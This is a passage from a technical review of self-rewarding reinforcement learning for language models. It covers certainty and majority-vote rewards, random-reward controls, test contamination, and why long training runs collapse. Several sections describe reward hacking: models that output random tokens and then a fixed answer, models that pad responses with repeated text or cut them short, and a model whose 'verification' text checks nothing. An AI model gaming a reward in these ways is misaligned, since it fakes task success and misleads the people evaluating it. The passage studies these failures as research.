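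None of these results shows that the most likely response is a good one. Huang, Block and colleagues describe this as a tacit assumption and test it separately. With seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. The assumption can fail because log-probability favours short responses. When Chen and colleagues trained a model towards a power of its starting distribution without correcting for length, its responses quickly became very short.

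Self-reward can therefore make a model's knowledge easier to use if the score the model computes is related to correctness, and that relationship has to be measured.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's responses after reweighting minus their accuracy before. To reweight them, the model scores its own responses and gives more weight to those with high scores, for example by discarding everything below a threshold.

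Suppose 40% of a model's responses are correct, and that when it checks them it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 32% of all responses correctly and 24% wrongly, so 57% of the accepted responses are correct. The gap between this and the original 40% is 17 points. The gap would be zero if the model accepted correct and wrong responses at the same rate, whatever that rate was, and negative if it accepted wrong responses at a higher rate.

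Song and colleagues show that the gain from a round of training is at least the gap minus whatever the training loses in imitating the selected responses. Their definition of the gap allows any scoring method, including a grade the model writes when prompted, so it applies to both self-judgment and certainty rewards.

One study measured the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it writes them, using prompted checks on mathematics problems with 128 responses to each. For small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of checking, even though these models solved some of the problems. For larger models it was often positive. When the checks used written justifications and scores, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with the computation used in the model's original training. Repeating the cycle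 of checking and training shrank the gap to about zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the size of the model. The cycle can only use up the model's existing advantage in checking, because nothing in it reliably renews that advantage.

Complexity theory explains why checking a puzzle solution or a proof might be easier than finding one, but it has little to do with facts, where there is nothing to search for. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When a fact later changed, the models switched to stating the new version but often accepted both versions as true.

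Song and colleagues, however, found that most models could not improve themselves on information retrieval tasks. The two findings are compatible. If a model recognises the right answer but almost never produces it, its ability to check doesn't help because there is rarely a correct response to select. Davidson and colleagues also use a different measure, directly comparing a model's accuracy at checking with its accuracy at answering. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and rejects every answer it sees judges about 80% of its own answers correctly, yet its checking cannot help it choose among them. The gain after selection is therefore more relevant for predicting what self-reward can achieve.

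### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a guarantee for many rounds of training. In each round the model generates n pairs of responses and scores them, and a loss in the style of DPO produces the next model, with the current one as the reference. The theorem limits the fraction of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit after T rounds is

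( 1 / (γ · δ · √n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ]

In this formula, κ₀ is the coverage C of the starting model, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a prompt's most likely response and the next most likely one. The constant c is the lowest probability of the most likely response across all prompts and rounds.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, and they give this as the reason self-rewarding works. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so the average κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the second term can never exceed the first. Additional rounds can therefore at most halve the limit, and the remaining term still depends on the starting model through c.

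The limit is also of little use for long text. If the most likely response to some prompt is as improbable as the 500-token response in the previous section, c is at most about 10⁻²³. The theorem then rules nothing out until the number of pairs is on the order of 10²³.

The guarantee also does not cover a model prompted to act as a judge. The paper's title and introduction refer to the self-rewarding models trained by Yuan and colleagues, which read a response and write a grade. But Fu and colleagues define the self-reward as log π(y | x), the log-probability of the response given the prompt. A grade comes from the model's distribution over possible grades, given both the response and the grading instructions. A model can give top marks to a response it would almost never write, or low marks to one it writes often, and the proof does not address either case.

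Even for log-probability rewards, success in the theorem means that the model has become confident in the response it favours, whether or not that response is correct. Prompted judges carry a different risk. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible a response is, and notes that its pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. This limit is simple arithmetic, but it means that the gap can be largest for the weakest models, because they give the most wrong answers that could earn full marks.

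### Full reward without an evaluator

Several of these proofs, including the theorem by Chen and colleagues and the first result of Hwang and colleagues, treat the policy as just a table of probabilities. A table has no internal state that could estimate whether a response is good, yet repeated updates still bring it to the maximum reward. It can also maximise log-probability or raw probability, which are functions of the policy itself, just by putting all its probability on one entry.

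A network trained on many questions could use an even simpler solution: end every response with the answer 0, whatever the question. All its samples would then agree, so every majority vote would give full reward. Training may not find this solution, because each update only reinforces responses that the model already produces.

An answer key does not require an evaluator either, but when responses are scored against a key, a mechanism that catches errors raises the reward whenever it corrects a wrong answer. With majority voting, the effect depends on the other samples. Suppose three of four responses to 17 × 24 give 398 because of a slip, and the fourth gives 408 because some internal check caught the slip. The fourth response receives the −1.73 calculated earlier, and the update weakens whatever produced it, including the check. If two of the other three had also given 408, the fourth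 response would have received +0.58, and the update would have strengthened the check.

Certainty rewards have a similar bias. The reward for a response falls when an evaluator leads the model to spread its probability over several continuations at a doubtful step, even if that uncertainty is justified, and rises when the evaluator helps the model settle quickly on one.

Self-judgment differs in that the model must be able to evaluate a response in order to grade it. But the policy can earn the highest grade just by writing the kind of text that the separate grading pass scores well. It can learn to do this from the rewards alone, without running any part of the grading while it writes.

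## Short training runs and the controls that test them

In runs of a few dozen updates, rewarding a model for its own confidence can raise its mathematics scores about as much as rewarding it for matching an answer key. In the most direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained several open models twice with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, once with rewards from the answer key and once with self-certainty as the reward (INTUITOR). The table gives each model's percentage correct on other mathematics problems (MATH) and on programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

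| Starting model | MATH, start | MATH, answer key | MATH, self-certainty | Code, start | Code, answer key | Code, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
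| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The Qwen models come from Alibaba, Llama from Meta and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. For every model, the two rewards lead to MATH scores within three points of each other. A score on a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so these differences are too small to show which reward is better. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a majority vote as the reward, and the model scored 63.6%, the same as when it was trained with the answer key.

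The programming results were more surprising, because the training problems contained no programming. Training with self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the answer key lowered it to 8.5%. On a second test, in which the model predicts a short program's output, its score rose from 23.6% to 41.6% with self-certainty and to 34.1% with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty encouraged the model to reason in words before writing code.

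Not every model showed this advantage. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the two rewards produced about the same LiveCodeBench scores, and OLMo barely improved with either. Even for the 3B model, the advantage depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the self-certainty run scored 8.1%, lower than before training.

The mathematics gain came early. After 10 updates, which used 1,280 problems, the self-certainty run on Qwen2.5-3B had reached 61.8% on MATH, slightly above its final score. The answer-key run was at 59.6% by then and overtook it later. Zhao and colleagues reached 67.2% by training with self-certainty on one pass through the problems and with the answer key on a second, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the answer key.

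Zhang and colleagues reported that EMPO, which rewards agreement in meaning, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* reported that 10 updates on a single unlabelled problem produced gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems with answers. Ten updates are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so they probably changed something simpler.

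### Format and length

Part of the change is in how the model presents its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a base model, meaning it has only learned to continue text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after training on self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues report that the base model often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and that the training largely removed this.

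*No Free Lunch* separated solving a problem from presenting the answer correctly. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty and examined the model's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500. Before training, the model got 291 answers right but put only 260 of them in the required format. After 20 updates it got 289 right, with 288 in the required format. Its score therefore rose by almost six points although it solved two fewer problems. After 40 updates it solved 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own counts show that this is the number of wrong answers.)

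Rewarding certainty can teach a model to put its answers in a box if its well-formatted responses are also its more confident ones. Learning this format does not require any estimate of whether the answer is right.

Response length can also affect scores. In one example from *No Free Lunch*, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer to a problem but kept rechecking it until the response hit the 3,072-token limit, so there was no final answer to grade. Words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" tend to come at points where the next token is uncertain, so a certainty reward makes them rarer. In the first 20 updates with self-certainty as the reward, their share of this model's text fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. With low token entropy as the reward, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 58.7% to 74.8% in 40 updates, probably in part because more responses finished within the limit.

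### Base and instruction-tuned models

If early gains come largely from presentation, instruction-tuned models, which are base models further trained to follow requests, should gain less. *No Free Lunch* tried three certainty rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and all three lowered its scores within 20 updates. Scores fell from 63.6% to between 57.9% and 62.1% on MATH-500, and from 86.0% to between 73.2% and 82.1% on GSM8K.

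The paper attributes the difference to entropy. To test this, it mixed the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. The base model (initial entropy 0.81) and mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved clearly. A mixture with 20% (entropy 0.44) and the pure instruction-tuned model (0.38) hardly improved. But adding more of the instruction-tuned weights presumably also makes the model better at following the answer format, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

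The rule also has exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained four points on MATH in the runs by Zhao and colleagues. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 72.2% on MATH-500 after 20 updates with the token-entropy reward. *No Free Lunch* counts Qwen3-4B as a base model, but Zuo and colleagues list the larger Qwen3-8B as instruction-tuned.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested their method RENT, which rewards low entropy, only on instruction-tuned models. They also trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone, a useful control for the presentation effect. RENT beat that control in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% after training with the format reward, and 27.0% after training with RENT.

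However, they trained on the test questions, without the answers, for four of their five benchmarks. For the fifth, GSM8K, they used its separate training questions. On GSM8K, RENT did slightly worse than the format reward on three of the six models and at most a point better on two others. Only Mistral-7B clearly benefited, scoring 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward.

Training on test questions is legitimate if the aim is to answer those particular questions. But a model can raise its score on them by giving its most common answer to each one more consistently, without getting better at new questions.

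### Exceeding the majority vote

TTRL also trains on the test questions, with the majority answer as the label. Zuo and colleagues obtained their largest average gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training, which rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Models from other families also improved on MATH-500, but by less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7%, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 40.8% to 51.0%. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so the gains were not confined to the questions used for training.

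After TTRL training on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-attempt accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than the starting model's accuracy by majority vote over 16 attempts. This exceeds the limit one might expect from training a model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise find by voting.

For the score to rise so far, training on some questions must have changed the majority answer on others. If each question had its own separate parameters, repeated voting would mostly confirm each initial majority, as in the analyses of the previous section. Zuo and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the model improves, its later votes are more accurate, and the better labels improve it further.

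Training on one question could improve answers to others by teaching mathematical skill or by teaching format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly answered 25.9% of the problems in the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, 36.3% in the middle level and 22.3% in the hardest. If mathematical skill had been its main limitation, it would have done best on the easiest problems. The untrained model also wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training on that level, its responses to those problems averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%. The untrained model was probably failing often for reasons that had little to do with difficulty, in which case a vote over its responses would understate its ability.

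Zuo and colleagues also ask how training can work when the majority answer is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of majority answers were correct, yet 92% of individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of responses. When the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong responses therefore didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

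That 92% overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the most common answer, which is wrong, 4 give the correct answer, and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 50 of the 64 rewards are accurate, or 78%. But the update reinforces only the 10 responses with the most common wrong answer and makes the 4 correct ones less likely. The accurate zero rewards can still make bad habits rarer, such as rambling without reaching an answer, but they don't identify the correct answer.

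### Rewards with no information in them

A stricter control replaces the signal with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, reports both figures. It also reports that Llama and OLMo2 gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 was released.

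Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. They also tested a reward directly relevant to TTRL. It used majority answers as labels, but only incorrect ones, so a response earned 1 for matching a wrong answer. This reward also noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. A large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that the labels were accurate.

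The model improves with random rewards even though, in the simplest account of training, the average update should be zero. The coin toss is independent of the response, so once GRPO has subtracted the group's average reward, each response is as likely to be pushed down as up by the same amount. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the improvement.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the response has a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. Random rewards have no average effect within this range, but outside it they push the probability back towards the range on average.

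For a token with a probability of 0.85, the top of the range is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push applies. Random rewards thus tend to strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons in the style of computer code, and strengthening this habit raises accuracy if it usually goes with correct answers. A model whose strongest habits are less useful would gain nothing.

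In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping is enough. They derived an upper bound on its bias and concluded that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They did find that clipping lowers the model's entropy under random rewards, so random rewards can have part of the effect of a certainty reward. But lower entropy did not by itself improve accuracy. If that holds generally, the gains from certainty rewards need a further explanation, such as which responses become more likely as entropy falls.

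#### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and solved it.

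Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed older problems much more often than newer ones. Given 60% of each problem, it reconstructed 42% of the AMC set and 20% of AIME 2024, but none of AIME 2025 or a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. It still answered 2.0% of the incomplete LiveMathBench problems correctly, presumably by guessing, since it had no text to recall.

To test training on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates arithmetic expressions. It combines whole numbers up to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes, in up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions of a given length and tested on 300 more. Because the answers often have many decimal places, they gave partial credit to close answers.

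With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared on ten-step ones. Inverting the rewards, so that good answers scored badly, quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's mathematical strength can't explain the gains on MATH-500, since that strength should have helped on the new problems too.

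But the new test, long decimal arithmetic, also leaves less room than the old test's competition problems for gains from format or a useful style of reasoning. Wu and colleagues note that the model is unsure of the answers to ten-step expressions, with typical token probabilities around 0.5, and that clipping has no effect on such tokens on average. On MATH-500, the model often gives the correct answer a high probability. In their account, then, contamination makes the correct answers likely because the model has memorized them, and clipping makes them even more likely.

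They also found that part of the gain has a simpler cause, the prompt format. Both Qwen base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt uses the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only returned it to the accuracy it already had without that format.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the memory explanation by studying what such training changes inside Qwen2.5. It hypothesizes that random, wrong or format-only rewards trigger retrieval of stored answers, which then overrides the model's general reasoning. Such a mechanism could raise accuracy on old problems without the model ever estimating whether an answer is right.

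#### The strength of the starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues offer a third explanation. A random reward does harm when it happens to favour wrong responses over right ones. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong responses, so it is harmed less and is more likely to improve. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, as well as in Qwen-Math, and conclude that contamination can't be the only cause. Their account explains why strong models are harmed less, but explains less clearly where the improvement comes from.

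Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this account with saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. They used synthetic arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. They compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

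When both versions were trained on responses written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both runs rewarded the same wrong responses by chance, so the number of those responses can't explain the difference. Something about the later model made it improve more from the same updates. Clipping could still contribute, because its effect depends on the probabilities of the model being trained. But Mao and colleagues found that the saved versions ranked similarly with supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the pattern doesn't require reinforcement learning.

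In another experiment, they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The rewards were still random. The model, a slightly later version of OLMo-2, scored 20.5% on real test problems before training, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Training must have strengthened behaviour that the instruction brings out, such as working step by step and giving a final answer.

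These results vary widely between runs. With responses from the earlier version, the best run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. A single run with random rewards can easily miss an effect like this or greatly exaggerate it.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the model can already almost do. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains, but only after the model began training on the selected text. This conclusion is compatible with the other explanations, since memorised answers and useful habits are both things a model may be close to using.

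### Which self-reward results survive

The headline results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the weakest evidence. They include the EMPO result and the TTRL gains of 36.7 points on MATH-500 and 27.3 points on AIME 2024. Random and deliberately wrong rewards also raise this model's score on MATH-500, and the model can reproduce many of the problems in the older benchmarks from memory. The information in the self-generated reward may still have contributed to the gains, but these results can't show how much.

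Results on other model families are more convincing. Several of the runs above contradict Wu and colleagues' claim that certainty and agreement rewards fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo. On OLMo-2, self-certainty raised the MATH score by 7.0 points, compared with 7.2 for rewards from the answer key. OLMo-2's training data is public, so anyone can check it for test problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, while random and wrong-majority rewards gave it little or no benefit in Wu and colleagues' runs. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two groups used different training setups and TTRL trained on the test questions, but it is still good evidence that a correct majority matters for this model.

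Tests on problems newer than the model have so far given little evidence that these rewards improve accuracy. *No Free Lunch* tested its models on AIME 2025, apparently using 26 of the problems. After 20 updates, Qwen3-4B went from 13 correct answers to 14 with two of the three certainty rewards and to 16 with the third. Qwen2.5-3B went from none to one with self-certainty. Differences of one to three problems could easily be due to chance.

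Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include random-reward and format-reward baselines, more than one model family, and benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

Two of the self-reward papers ran a random-reward baseline themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, while self-certainty improved it. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared four rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

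| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 | 11.0 | 90.6 |
| Random | 52.8 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| Self-certainty | 55.5 | 20.0 | 92.9 |
| Majority vote | 55.9 | 17.2 | 93.3 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7 | 27.0 | 91.1 |

All three self-generated rewards beat the random one on average. Random rewards gave almost the same scores as the format reward on every benchmark, so the small gain from random rewards may come from formatting. RENT's lead over the other two self-generated rewards depends on AIME, where it answered about two or three more of the 30 problems correctly, after training on those same problems. Without AIME, RENT and majority voting are nearly equal, and self-certainty is about a point behind.

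On GSM8K, where the test questions were new to the model, majority voting and self-certainty beat random rewards by about two points, and RENT was level with them. The starting model already answered 90.6% of these questions correctly, which left little room for any reward to make a difference.

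## Long training runs and why they collapse

The gains in the previous section came mostly from short runs. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for much longer, rewarding majority answers on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems. On three other sets of competition problems, the model at first did as well as one trained with the answer key, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising, the pattern that defines collapse.

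To test whether poor settings caused the decline, He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the number of responses per problem. They did this separately for majority voting, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and raw probability. Nearly all the settings led to a decline, though they affected when it came. Even a run that combined the most stabilizing choices collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

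He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but in their experiments its timing varied widely with the starting model. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what an answer key would have given. It is zero for a problem if every response gives the same wrong answer. With majority voting, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for the whole run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-1.5B but had extra training on long worked solutions. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key.

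In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with a majority-vote reward and examined what the model wrote after it collapsed. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped, the model moved sharply away from its starting point, and accuracy fell. By the end it was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This shortcut, described in the mathematical section, earns nearly full reward without any estimate of whether an answer is right.

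Training on self-certainty can end just as badly. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used self-certainty as the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on MATH. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. In another of their comparisons, accuracy under the same reward fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%, so the severity varies widely between runs.

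In one of their examples, such a model was solving a problem about divisors and computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and "verified" the divisors without including 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at its most accurate stage. The model still wrote as if it were checking its work, but this did not correct the answer. Text that sounds like self-evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model is evaluating its work and using the result to guide what it writes.

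### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards that He and colleagues compared failed in three different ways, and much of the difference comes from their formulas. One reward was the response's raw probability, which falls with every extra token, so the model trained on it learned to write very short answers.

The token entropy and log-probability rewards are averaged over tokens, so a model can raise them by padding its response with predictable text. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. Adding 800 tokens of a repeated phrase, at 0.01 nats each, brings the average down to about 0.11 without changing the solution. The models trained on these two rewards filled their responses with repetition.

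Self-certainty and majority voting led to the slowest decline, and neither caused a collapse during the first pass through the problems. A majority vote depends only on final answers, so neither padding nor brevity raises it directly. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty causes a slower decline because it compares each token distribution with the uniform one instead of maximizing probability. That explanation is less convincing, because self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, so predictable padding should raise it too.

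The rewards ranked differently on programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty rewards, mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that had stayed stable under majority voting. Self-certainty did worst, with accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaking at about 15% and falling to 9.3% by step 200.

All four rewards were averages per token, yet by step 100 the models' responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens when the rewards came from real program tests. The models trained on the other three rewards were instead writing close to the 8,192-token limit by steps 150 to 170, with almost no entropy. When Jin and colleagues sampled 8 or 12 responses per problem instead of 16, the models trained on those three rewards ended up writing short answers.

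A score averaged per token also improves when a model cuts uncertain text, and a reasoning model that starts out writing thousands of tokens of exploration has a lot of it to cut. The formula determines which responses score highest, but the starting model and training settings affect which of these the model learns to produce first.

### What happens to individual problems

To see how training on a single problem changes a model's answer, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely token at every step. Training changed whether this answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already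 gave.

In the two cases that improved, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the step-by-step answer was not. Training moved the model towards a correct response to which it already assigned high probability, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

Training on wrong answers can still help with other problems. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each separately. In every case, the model began to answer two other problems correctly. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was already close to answering them correctly.

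A larger test used 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The gain cannot have come from correct labels. It resembles the gains from deliberately wrong labels described in the previous section, and could come from more regular formatting or reasoning.

Training can also make a model lose correct answers that initially had the most votes. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Overall, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Weaker models lost more. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems and learned to solve 0.2%,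 while Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and learned to solve 0.4%.

The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer to such a problem can still win the vote. On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none in the final third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the correct one rarely came back.

These counts probably make training look worse than it was. In the same study, Llama's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That rise is hard to reconcile with severe losses on more than half the problems, unless many of the losses were partial or the score was measured earlier in the run. The "learned" category also leaves out problems that the model sometimes solved at the start and solved more reliably later.

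Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, is a useful warning sign that needs no labels. It rises while answers are still competing and drops once they settle, before accuracy visibly falls. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that noise in early votes often determines which answer becomes the majority.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

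A certainty reward is useful only while correct responses tend to score higher than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found that this was still true after training with INTUITOR. On MATH-500, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses better in the model they rewarded for self-certainty than in the one they trained with the answer key.

Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on INTUITOR, found the reverse for code. Confidence separated correct from wrong solutions less well in a model trained on self-certainty than in one trained on program tests. They compared the models after 105 steps, using eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem. They measured separation as the chance that a model is more confident in a random correct solution than in a random wrong one, minus the chance of the opposite. The self-certainty model scored lower on all four confidence measures. Its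 confidence had risen about equally for correct and wrong solutions, and the two distributions overlapped more.

Training suffers when correct and wrong solutions get similar scores, because the updates then favour wrong solutions almost as often as correct ones. If every score rose by the same amount, it would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group average.

The two results may describe different stages of training. Zhao and colleagues penalized the INTUITOR model for moving away from the starting model, and it was still accurate when they measured it. Jin and colleagues used no such penalty and measured their model after its responses had become drastically shorter. The two studies also differed in subject, and neither comparison shows conclusively what happens late in training on mathematics.

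Both comparisons also pool responses to different problems. A model is usually more confident and more often correct on easy problems, so correct responses can show higher confidence overall even if confidence cannot rank several answers to the same problem. GRPO relies entirely on ranking answers to the same problem. Ghimire and colleagues, who published the PRISM training framework in 2026, reported only weak correlations between confidence and correctness.

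The grades a model gives itself can inflate in a similar way, as the next section describes. Its hidden states may also contain information about correctness that is missing from its token probabilities, which researchers can look for with probes.

### Why many problems are worse than few

Surprisingly, training can be more stable with fewer problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, with a majority-vote reward and 600 updates per run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of the runs with 512 did.

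Each update used 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Repetition therefore can't be the cause of the collapse. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. When the training set is small, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, so training stops by itself. A large set continues to provide problems to which the model gives different answers.

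Certainty rewards lack this stopping point because their scores almost never tie. That may be why using a small training set helped Jin and colleagues less. When they trained on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test set, accuracy fell more slowly than with their main training set, but self-certainty still lowered it from 16% to 10%.

#### A vote on one problem

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a model simple enough to solve. Every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy answers + with probability p. The logit z = ln( p / (1 − p) ) expresses the same preference, so z = 0 means an even split and z = 0.5 means p = 0.62.

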